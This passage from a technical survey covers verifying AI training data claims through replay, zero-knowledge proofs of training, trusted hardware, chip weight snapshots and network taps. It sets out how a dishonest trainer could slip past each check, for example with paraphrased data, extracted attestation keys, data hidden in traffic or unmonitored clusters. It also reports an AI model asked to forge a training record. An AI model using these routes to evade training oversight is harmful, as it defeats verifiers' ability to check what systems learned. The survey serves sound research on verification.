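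The guarantee Liu and Sharma prove is also weaker than the test results suggest. In the worst case, a forger alters the weights without affecting the projection or the optimizer state, and only comparing one random weight can reveal the change. If the change affects 1,000 weights out of a billion, a replay has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. It's unclear whether such a small change could teach a model anything useful.

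A more practical concern is that the trainer controls the machine that runs the recording program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its keys, a technique called white-box cryptography, and assume that the trainer cannot extract, alter or imitate it. If that assumption fails, the trainer can sign any record it likes. To test the assumption, they asked Kimi K3, an AI model, to produce a valid record for a network trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. Liu and Sharma call this a minimal exercise, not a full security audit, and a company with its own engineers and months to prepare would be a much stronger attacker.

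Training code can contain data, so the program also measures the size of the compiled code that performs each update. Ten million tokens of forum text would add roughly 40 megabytes, which should be noticeable.

The starting weights are harder to check. Liu and Sharma give the verifier a copy and assume it would notice if the trainer had hidden much information in them, but inspecting weights does not reveal what data produced them. As with other replay schemes, the verifier would need either starting weights generated from a public seed or a record of the training that produced them.

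Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume that the recording program supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, which the trainer could not forge even with full control of the machine. The working system instead uses scrambled code because it is faster.

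## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a verifier check a training run without trusting the trainer's machine or seeing the data or weights. The trainer publishes commitments to its dataset and finished weights, along with a proof, a file that anyone can check with far less computation than training took. If the check passes, the verifier can be almost certain that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. The proof covers every step of the run, and producing one takes so much computation that researchers have managed it only for small models or for single steps of larger ones.

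### What the proof establishes and hides

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition. The training algorithm C is public. It takes the data and some random numbers, which determine choices such as the order of the examples:

model = C(data, rand)

The trainer commits to the data, the random numbers and the model. The verifier receives these commitments, the proof and the settings of the run, including the architecture, the number of steps and the learning rate. The definition has three main requirements:

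- **Correctness.** An honest trainer's proof always passes. (Cryptographers often call this "completeness", which has nothing to do with whether a declared dataset is complete.)
- **Soundness.** No feasible amount of computation gives a dishonest trainer more than a negligible chance of passing with a different model.
- **Zero knowledge.** Someone with no access to the data or the weights could write a program whose output looks just like a real proof, so a real proof can't contain usable information about either. The program can only do this because it gets to choose the verifier's random questions in advance.

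Soundness is a suitable requirement when the trainer may have a reason to lie. Jia and colleagues counted a forged log as a successful attack only if forging it took less work than training, but Garg and colleagues require the verifier to reject a false claim no matter how much feasible work went into it. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to a method based on decision trees and also requires that anyone who produces a valid proof know a dataset that leads to the model.

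Secrecy and shortness are separate properties of a proof. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people in cryptocurrency often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short. A regulator that can't afford to replay the training needs a short proof, and a company with trade secrets needs one that doesn't reveal them.

### Training as arithmetic on whole numbers

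Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, with sums and products that wrap around at p. The trainer therefore has to turn decimals into whole numbers. Suppose the trainer multiplies everything by 100 and uses p = 10,007. Then 1.25 becomes 125, 0.5 becomes 50, and −0.5 becomes 10,007 − 50 = 9,957.

Addition works directly on numbers scaled up by 100, but multiplication needs a correction. For example, 1.25 × 0.5 becomes 125 × 50 = 6,250, which stands for 62.5 instead of 0.625. The trainer has to divide by 100 and round, but a field has no rounding operation, so the trainer must separately prove that it rounded correctly after every multiplication. Garg and colleagues also replaced the smooth curve in their model with three straight lines, because the curve uses exponentials, which are even harder to handle than rounding.

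In return, the arithmetic is exact, so every computer gets the same answer and the verifier doesn't have to allow for reproduction error. The trainer can also encode its numbers as polynomials, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. A single wrong number therefore changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, and a check at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

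### Checking a sum without redoing it

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. For example, multiplying the lists a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (2, 1, 2, 1) entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 14. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

Label the four positions with two bits, x and y, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The formulas a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y and b(x, y) = 2 − y then reproduce the lists, but they also give values at other points, such as (5, 3). The protocol uses those extra values:

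1. The trainer claims that the sum is 14. It adds up the terms over y and sends the result as a formula in x, g₁(x) = 4 + 6x. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 4 + 10 = 14.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The trainer now has to show that the terms with x = 5 add up to g₁(5) = 34.
3. The trainer sends those terms as a formula in y, g₂(y) = (11 + y)(2 − y) = 22 − 9y − y². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 22 + 12 = 34.
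4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and calculates g₂(3) = −14. It compares this with the lists themselves: a(5, 3) × b(5, 3) = 14 × (−1) = −14.

A trainer who claimed 15 would need a false first formula, such as 4 + 7x. At x = 5 this gives 39 instead of the true value, 34, so the trainer would have to defend another false sum in the next round. The last comparison would fail unless one of the random numbers was a point where the false and true formulas agree. There are at most two such points in each round, and the random numbers are drawn from fields that can have about 2²⁵⁴ elements.

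Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. To check a whole matrix product C = AB, the verifier picks a random point (u, v) and runs the protocol once on

C(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k) · B(k, v)

If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ at that point.

The verifier needs the value of each matrix at one random point but must not see the matrix. The trainer therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed polynomial at any chosen point. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the basic protocol would still leak some of these values, so the trainer hides them inside further commitments. The two sides don't need to exchange messages, because the trainer can derive each "random" number by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

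### Lookup tables for the other operations

A network also applies non-linear functions, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these, both sides agree on a public table of all valid input-output pairs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose each pair is packed into one number, the table holds 3, 5 and 8, and the trainer used 5, 5 and 8. The trainer commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier picks a random β, and the trainer proves that

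Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where s stands for the values used, t for the table and m for the counts. Here both sides equal 2/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 8). If the trainer had used 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(β + 6), and no choice of counts could match it except at a few unlucky values of β.

A table of exponentials precise enough for a language model would be far too long. Liao and colleagues avoid a single table of 2⁸⁰ entries by splitting each input into five 16-bit parts, looking up each part in its own table of 65,536 entries, and multiplying the results. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

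### Linking one step to the next

The proof for a training step covers the calculation of the loss, the gradient and the update. It starts from a commitment to the current weights and ends with a commitment to the new ones, which the next step's proof must start from. If every proof is valid and the commitments match, the released weights follow from the starting weights and the committed data.

Garg and colleagues link the batches to the dataset with a separate permutation check. It shows that a later pass over the data uses the same examples as before in a different order, so the trainer can't add new ones.

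Without further compression, the verifier would have to check a proof for every training step. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids this through recursion. Each new proof establishes that the latest step was correct and that a valid proof exists for all the steps before it. The verifier checks only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to verify, however long the training run was.

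### What remains on trust

Such a chain rules out most of the forgeries that work against replay. The trainer can't invent checkpoints, train off the record and swap in the weights, or hide false results within a tolerance. A near-zero learning rate would be visible in the settings. Since every batch comes from the committed dataset, the proof also establishes that the declared data is complete for the part of training it covers. Replay can establish this only by repeating every step. In principle, a trainer could still look for a different dataset that leads to exactly the same weights, unless it had to commit to the data before training.

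The verifier has to trust that the committed data came from where the provider says it did. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. Garg and colleagues also assume an honest commitment. The company in the running example could commit to paraphrases of the exploit forums, train on them as declared, and produce a valid proof.

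The trainer can use the same techniques to prove facts about the committed data, such as that it contains certain examples. The trainer could also attach certificates showing where each page came from. Allen and colleagues describe "oracles", programs that prove they fetched a page from a particular website. This would help against mislabelled sources, but not if someone had first copied the forum posts to a permitted site.

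The proof doesn't cover where the starting weights came from. As with replay, the trainer needs either a proof of training for the earlier model they were taken from or a random seed it couldn't choose. Garg and colleagues note that the verifier could supply the randomness.

The third gap is that the model in the proof may not be the model in use. A trainer who trains on GPUs as usual and then repeats the run in whole-number arithmetic will get two different sets of weights, because small rounding differences grow during training. The proof applies only to the second set, so the trainer would have to release that model, and users would need some way to check that they were using it.

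The provider of a model behind an API could attach to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it. These proofs have become much faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights, and a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens per second on a single GPU for a model with 31 billion weights.

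### What existing systems prove

Garg and colleagues built a proof of a complete training run for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. They trained the model on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about a second, and the same training in a finite field took 11.5 seconds. Generating the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they didn't time. Checking the data took just over an hour of this, and the trainer could reuse those checks for another model. The verifier needed less than half a minute.

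The proof handles rounding with a technique called MPC-in-the-head. The trainer splits its numbers among many imaginary participants, simulates them doing the calculation together, and commits to what each one saw. The verifier then inspects a random few of them. What those few saw reveals nothing about the data, but if the trainer cheated, the verifier will almost certainly find an inconsistency. An earlier proof system ran out of memory on a linear model with only 2,000 data points.

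*zkDL* (2023) extended proofs of training to neural networks with several layers. It proves a training step on 64 examples in under a second for an eight-layer network with ten million weights. Once the trainer has committed to all the intermediate results, the proofs for different layers and steps are independent, so the system can generate them in parallel and combine them.

Kaizen handles a network of similar size, an image classifier called VGG-11, and adds the recursion that lets one short proof cover the whole run, which takes much longer. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported 22 minutes per step of 16 images in their preprint, and a later paper reported about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 78,000 steps, like the ones Jia and colleagues replayed, would take more than two years to prove.

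Tan and co-authors (2025) prove that the final weights lie close to the optimum for the committed data. They don't prove the individual training steps, so the length of the run doesn't matter. In the earlier example of a model whose only weight is the mean of 1, 2 and 9, the optimum is 4. If the trainer had secretly added the number 12, the weight would be 6, and the proof would fail. An undeclared item that moved the weight only slightly could still pass. The approach also needs a model with a well-defined optimum, which large neural networks lack.

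For language models, the proofs cover fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, applies to LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small add-on matrices. Proving one training step on a single example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the slowest rates, proving a fine-tuning run on 1,500 examples, processed one at a time, would take two weeks. Verifying each step takes less than four seconds.

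When Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA again, proving one training step on a 2,048-token text took 327 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Their survey includes a newer system, VFT, that proves LoRA steps in 17 to 31 seconds and combines them into one certificate for the whole run. Neither system reveals anything about what the original model was trained on, so the company could have used the forums to train that model.

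In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a misleadingly named "proof of training". It lets a trainer prove what loss a finished model has on a text, but not how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. For a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues say that the protocol doesn't cover the calculation of gradients or include the training data in what it proves.

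This could still be useful to an outsider who can't see the weights. Liang and colleagues suggest using the proven loss on a chosen text as a membership test. The verifier could trust the loss value, but would still face the usual difficulties of inferring from it whether the text was in the training data.

### Why proving takes so long

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs of training take so much computation. AI chips are built to multiply 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller operations. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate result and then commit to them all. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, the data totalled 2.9 terabytes, which fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handled one layer at a time.

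The slowest part depends on the system and the length of the text, so no single improvement would remove the bottleneck. Some of the work doesn't grow with the text, such as proving values of the fixed weights, which took about 12 seconds for the larger LoRA model at both 64 and 2,048 tokens.

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a leading model's training in this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, accept this as a fair estimate for existing methods. They propose a different design that they estimate would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

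### Proving a sample of the run

The saving comes mainly from proving much less. As with random replay, the trainer first records the whole run and then has to justify randomly chosen parts of it:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The trainer performs one step on them and proves it in full, which ties the description to real computation.
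3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add them to a public chain. Network monitors separately record the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results. The trainer repeats the necessary calculations on ordinary GPUs.
5. The trainer proves that the repeated results match the published hashes and that the chosen entries are correct.

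The proof uses the same floating-point numbers the GPU used. It splits each one into its sign, exponent and significand, treats these as integers, and checks that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded according to its own rules. This would remove the difference between the proved model and the released one.

But it also means giving up the sumcheck protocol, which relies on being able to rearrange a sum without changing the result. With rounding, adding in a different order gives a slightly different total, so the check would reject honest work. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product, and the trainer proves each one separately. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry is wrong in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384, the chance of catching it is about 0.014%.

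Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worked out the costs for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights:

| Component | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Target for improved code; a current version costs about twice as much |
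| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | $50,000 a year | 81 terabytes of storage |
| Proofs | $326,000 | Assumed proving speed and size of each proof |

Nobody has built the system, so the total is a projection. The estimate for proofs covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only ten complete steps out of 100,000. Each complete step would take about seven hours to prove on 1,024 GPUs, even with sampled entries. The 500,000-fold and 2% to 10% estimates are therefore for very different levels of assurance.

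### How well sampling would catch hidden data

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues focus on limits on computing power, where a cheating trainer would need to hide a great deal. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks Q random inputs against the committed dataset, the chance of detection is

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

To have a 99% chance of detecting undeclared data, the auditor needs 7 checks if the trainer used twice the declared data and 49 if it used 10% more. In the GPT-2 run, ten million tokens of forum text would add only about 0.11% to the declared data, so the auditor would need roughly 4,100 checks. That may be practical, since each check only compares an input with the dataset.

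The formula assumes that the published hashes describe the inputs the trainer used. The company could instead train on the forums elsewhere and insert the resulting weights at one step. In a run of 100,000 steps, the 10,610 checks in the proposed budget would together have about a 10% chance of landing on that step at least once. Most checks would examine only one operation in the step, so even a check that landed there might miss the switch.

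The trainer can also make promises about the data at the start, for instance that a public classifier would flag less than a certain share of it. The trainer would prove this from a random sample, which can show that the flagged share is small but not that it is zero.

### The unsolved parts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They list 13 open problems. The one they consider most likely to make the design unworkable is that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. They propose starting with a model of at least a million weights, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they found a fundamental obstacle at that stage.

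Exact repeatability is another problem because it accounts for most of the overhead added to training. The slowest part is the gradient calculation for attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other. Forcing it to add numbers in a fixed order makes it 23% to 82% slower, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Different makes of chip also round differently, so each would need its own version of the proof. The network records also have unsolved problems, including how to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model.

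Hardware faults complicate any scheme that demands exact results. Large clusters miscalculate without warning about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of this size would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. An honest trainer would fail a check that landed on one of them. A dishonest trainer could also blame a fault for a step it had falsified, because nobody has a reliable test to distinguish faults from falsification.

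Storage limits what the auditor can choose. The weights from each step take up 810 gigabytes, so keeping all 100,000 sets would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could keep only some of them and recreate the rest by exact replay, but it would then have to save everything else that affected those steps.

The design also covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a small part of the network chosen during the calculation. The trainer would have to prove those choices too. Reinforcement learning needs a larger extension, because the model generates its own training data. The proof would have to show that the recorded attempts came from the model as it was at that point in training, and that the trainer scored them as declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues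 suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the attempts.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

If the sumcheck protocol could tolerate rounding, the trainer would not have to prove thousands of entries one by one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the largest part of the proof could then take 10 to 100 times less computation. Bitan and colleagues took a first step with a version of the protocol for approximate sums. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended it to calculations with many layers of additions and multiplications.

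In the protocol, the prover and the verifier both round their numbers. The verifier always accepts an honest proof when the claimed result y differs from the exact result C(x) by at most Δ₀, and almost always rejects when they differ by more than a larger limit, Δ.

In a finite field, a false formula matches the true one at only a few points. With rounded numbers, it can come close at many points, so a dishonest trainer could shrink the error a little in each round until it fell within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by drawing the random numbers from a circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how much the error shrinks, and by setting a separate limit for each round.

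These are theorems, not a working system, and they don't yet fit training well. The number of digits the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the calculation. A training run repeats the whole network thousands of times, so a trainer would probably have to prove one step at a time. The guarantee also applies to the exact mathematical result, which differs from what a GPU produces. For an exclusion claim, Δ creates the same weakness as replay with a tolerance. If the forum posts in a batch changed a step's result by less than Δ₀, the company could leave them out of the committed data and still pass.

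## Evidence from chips and networks

The records described so far all come from the trainer. If the verifier only samples these records, a trainer could log a slightly different run from the one that produced the released model and join the two at a step that nobody checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of "phantom computations", which leave mutually consistent commitments to work that never took place. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence not written by the trainer. It could come from the chips that did the training, from a protected processor that signs a statement about its work, or from a device on the cables between machines.

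### Fingerprints of the weights in memory

In Shavit's design, every chip occasionally records the weights it is holding:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the trainer's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash where no other program can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
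3. Later, an inspector picks chips at random and reads their hashes.
4. For each hash, the trainer has to supply the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
5. The two sides replay parts of that transcript on a trusted cluster to check that the declared training leads to the recorded weights.

Each chip has to save snapshots of its weights at random moments, or the trainer could load false weights just before each snapshot. A large model is split across many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of it. But a piece still contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to find a different training run that produces the same ones.

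At one snapshot every ten days, 95% of the chips in a month-long run would record at least one. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 chips and uses about 1,000 of them for a month, enough for a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Inspecting about 245 random chips would give a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. Larger runs use more chips, so they need fewer inspections. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

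Those numbers apply to whole undeclared runs, and a small undeclared data source is much harder to catch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 405 billion weights on the ten million tokens of forum text would therefore take about seven chip-hours at the peak speed Shavit assumes, or about four minutes on 100 chips. There is about a 3% chance that any of the chips would take a snapshot in that time.

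The company could also use chips that keep no such records. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lack the necessary security features. Shavit would exempt some newer chips too, because neural network training can't easily be distinguished from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising the largest training runs by their number of chips, steady load and patterns of communication. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for showing that a data centre's work doesn't include such a run. Neither approach is designed to detect a few minutes of extra training.

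The verifier has to trust the chipmaker, which writes and signs the firmware and could leave a way to switch off the logging. The verifier also needs a register of who owns which chips, starting at the factory. Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, but the weight snapshots are still a proposal.

### Signed statements from trusted hardware

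A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. It can also prove to an outsider which program it is running, a process called attestation. A training run could use it like this:

1. The trainer and verifier agree on a training program that hashes all the data it reads.
2. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in.
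3. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. The program trains the model and issues a signed statement with the hashes of the data, the starting weights and the final weights.

If the hardware and the program work as intended, no undeclared batch can enter the training run. This gives the verifier about as much assurance as a zero-knowledge proof of every step, with far less computation, but the verifier has to trust the hardware manufacturer. The company could still declare paraphrases of the forum posts, or start from weights it had already trained on the posts.

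Unlike weight snapshots, this hardware is on sale, in Intel and AMD server processors and in Nvidia GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass a check. The system then encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

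Obtaining the signed reports takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a complete attestation on an Intel machine with an Nvidia H200. Training itself becomes much slower, because the GPUs have to encrypt and authenticate the gradients they exchange at every step. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), a training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and almost 42 times as long for the worst-affected model. The encrypted GPU links in Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems should reduce this slowdown. Allen and colleagues also identify encryption of data in transit as the main source of overhead, and consider it a particular problem for training.

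One way to limit the cost is to protect only part of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the weights, the optimizer state and the random numbers in a protected processor and sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU. The processor then repeats a random sample of them. This works on older GPUs, but a few false gradients could escape the sample, as with any random replay. (Liu and Sharma's recording program also checks a random sample, with scrambled code in place of protected hardware.)

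A third party could also run the training instead of the developer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform to which a developer submits a model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model and returns it with a signed record, including hashes that anyone can compare with the files. The prototype handles only classification and regression on images and tables. To train a large language model, the platform's operator would need a cluster as big as the developer's.

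### When the trainer owns the hardware

Cloud customers use trusted hardware to protect their data from the company that runs the machines. A verifier has a harder problem, because the suspect may own the building and have months of unsupervised access to the chips. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. Researchers have since published physical attacks on commercial trusted hardware, including some that recover the keys used to sign attestations.

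A well-funded trainer with a signing key extracted from a chip could sign a statement about a run that never took place, and the verifier couldn't tell from the statement that it was false. Attestation alone is therefore weak evidence when the trainer is able to extract a key. Shavit proposes inspecting the chips afterwards, since most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide, especially if the chips come in tamper-evident packaging.

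Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary, and so assumes that guards, cameras or sensors watch the equipment all the time. Governments may not trust the manufacturers either. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

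### Recording the traffic between machines

Training a large model requires many machines, which exchange data at every step. A network tap copies this traffic from the cable without changing it. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the tap hashes the traffic, and the trainer must later show that a replay of the declared training produces the same messages.

Suppose machine A multiplies an input by 2 and sends the result to machine B, which multiplies it by 3. The loss is half the squared difference between B's output and a target. The company trains on a forum post with input 1 and target 8, so A sends 2 and B gets an output of 6. To correct A's weight, B sends back the gradient 3 × (6 − 8) = −6. The tap hashes both messages. If the company later claims it trained on a recipe instead, with input 1.5 and target 10, the replay will produce the messages 3 and −3, and the hashes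 won't match.

A tap that records everything also makes it harder for a trainer to hide undeclared training. If the company trained the model with 405 billion weights on the forum posts for four minutes, it would normally need many machines, and the messages between them would not match any declared step. The verifier could notice this unexplained traffic without replaying any training.

The network tap could miss the training of smaller models entirely, because GPUs inside one machine communicate over their own links. A single GPU at peak speed would need only a few seconds to train the 124-million-weight GPT-2 on the forum text, and would send nothing over the network. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider it very difficult to tap the links of individual chips, which carry terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes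 per second and are easier to tap, but tapping them reveals less of the computation.

The verifier can own the tap, so it doesn't have to trust the trainer's chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version for existing clusters that uses network cards with signed firmware, but the verifier must again trust the manufacturer. Commercial taps are available, though nobody has yet built an open design that both sides can inspect and that hashes at the required 400 gigabits per second. One of Nvidia's current network cards reaches about a fifth of that speed. The hashing takes no GPU time, and the main burden on the trainer is again making every step exactly repeatable.

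### Watching the edge of the data centre

A tap can also sit where cables enter and leave a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway there that hashes all the traffic. The trainer keeps the original data, and the verifier keeps only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the trainer has to load the matching data into a secure facility and show that the work it declared explains that data.

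Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives the trainer a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The trainer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

As with random replay, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the total number of records. If the trainer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The same number of checks on the incoming training data would probably find the forum text in the GPT-2 run, but would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding it in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

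The gateway is meant to stop a trainer from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, and it is worse at stopping hidden data from coming in. Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden messages in incoming traffic for future work, so the company could disguise its 40 megabytes of forum text as customers' prompts. Data could also leave undetected if verifiers tolerate small rounding differences when they replay a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide 40 megabits per second in those answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

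None of this evidence covers a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. The company could train on the forums in such a cluster and then bring the weights into the monitored data centre. But a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes and would be much harder to disguise than the forum text. To rule out weights or files already stored on the machines, a verifier could use a memory-wiping technique that Cankaya describes. The machines fill all their storage with random data, and the verifier checks random positions against a time limit. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

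The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway's components have been in use for longer. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, but those systems monitor companies that have little reason to attack them.

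### How soon verifiers could rely on it

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six kinds of verification, three technical and three based on people. They conclude that without substantial further research, states could probably get around the technical ones, which include chip features and network taps. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

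In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One route would combine specialised monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides had checked. They reach this view even though they assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that some of the work will be secret.

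Cankaya's MIRI paper sets design requirements for a system that governments could add to existing clusters within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. It leaves basic engineering questions open, such as whether passive splitters work reliably at the speeds of AI networks. Monitoring training would also require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new chips built for verification to take six to ten years, and a proof of concept of their own system to take about three.

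The main disagreement is over what to build. New chips could reveal the most about a computation but would take the longest to design and install. Taps could be ready sooner, but they need exact replay and constant physical security. The forecasts also concern large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. A system that works at that scale could still miss a few minutes of training on forum posts.

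## Whether a verifier can show that flagged sources were left out

Suppose the company in the running example commits to its dataset before training and keeps a full record of the run. To confirm that it left out the exploit forums, a verifier must still establish that the committed dataset contains no flagged material (absence) and that the company trained on nothing outside it (completeness). If both sides agree on what to look for, a trainer can prove absence exactly. Completeness is harder, because some undeclared data could escape notice unless a proof or a replay covers every step. This gap matters more if a small amount of data can do harm.

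### Proving that an item is absent

An ordinary Merkle tree lets a trainer prove that an item is in a dataset. To prove that an item is missing, the trainer has to sort the items before building the tree. Suppose the leaves are 12, 27, 45 and 60, in that order, and the verifier asks about 33:

1. The trainer reveals 27 and 45, along with the hashes of the other two leaves.
2. The verifier hashes 27 and 45, combines the four hashes in pairs, and checks that the result matches the published root.
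3. The positions in the tree show that 27 is the second leaf and 45 is the third, so they are neighbours.
4. In a sorted list, 33 would have to come between them, so it is absent.

In a real dataset, each leaf would be the hash of a page, read as a number. With a billion pages, the trainer would have to reveal at most about 60 hashes per proof, or two kilobytes. Proving that 50,000 forum pages are absent would take no more than 100 megabytes.

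The proof is reliable only if the leaves are in order. A trainer whose data included 33 could arrange the leaves as 12, 27, 45, 33. Then 27 and 45 would still be neighbours, and a false proof that 33 is absent would pass. The verifier therefore has to check the order of the whole list once, either by reading all the hashes (32 gigabytes for a billion pages) or through a zero-knowledge proof that each hash is larger than the one before. Checking random pairs is not enough, because a single misplaced leaf can hide a page.

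Liu and Sharma instead use a Bloom filter, on a public website where trainers can post their training records. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each short run of tokens in the training data sets a few bits to 1, at positions that depend on its hash. If a run from a forum post would set bits 14, 90 and 203, but bit 90 is still 0, the recorded data did not contain that run. If all three bits are 1, other runs may have set them, so the filter cannot prove that the recorded data contained the run.

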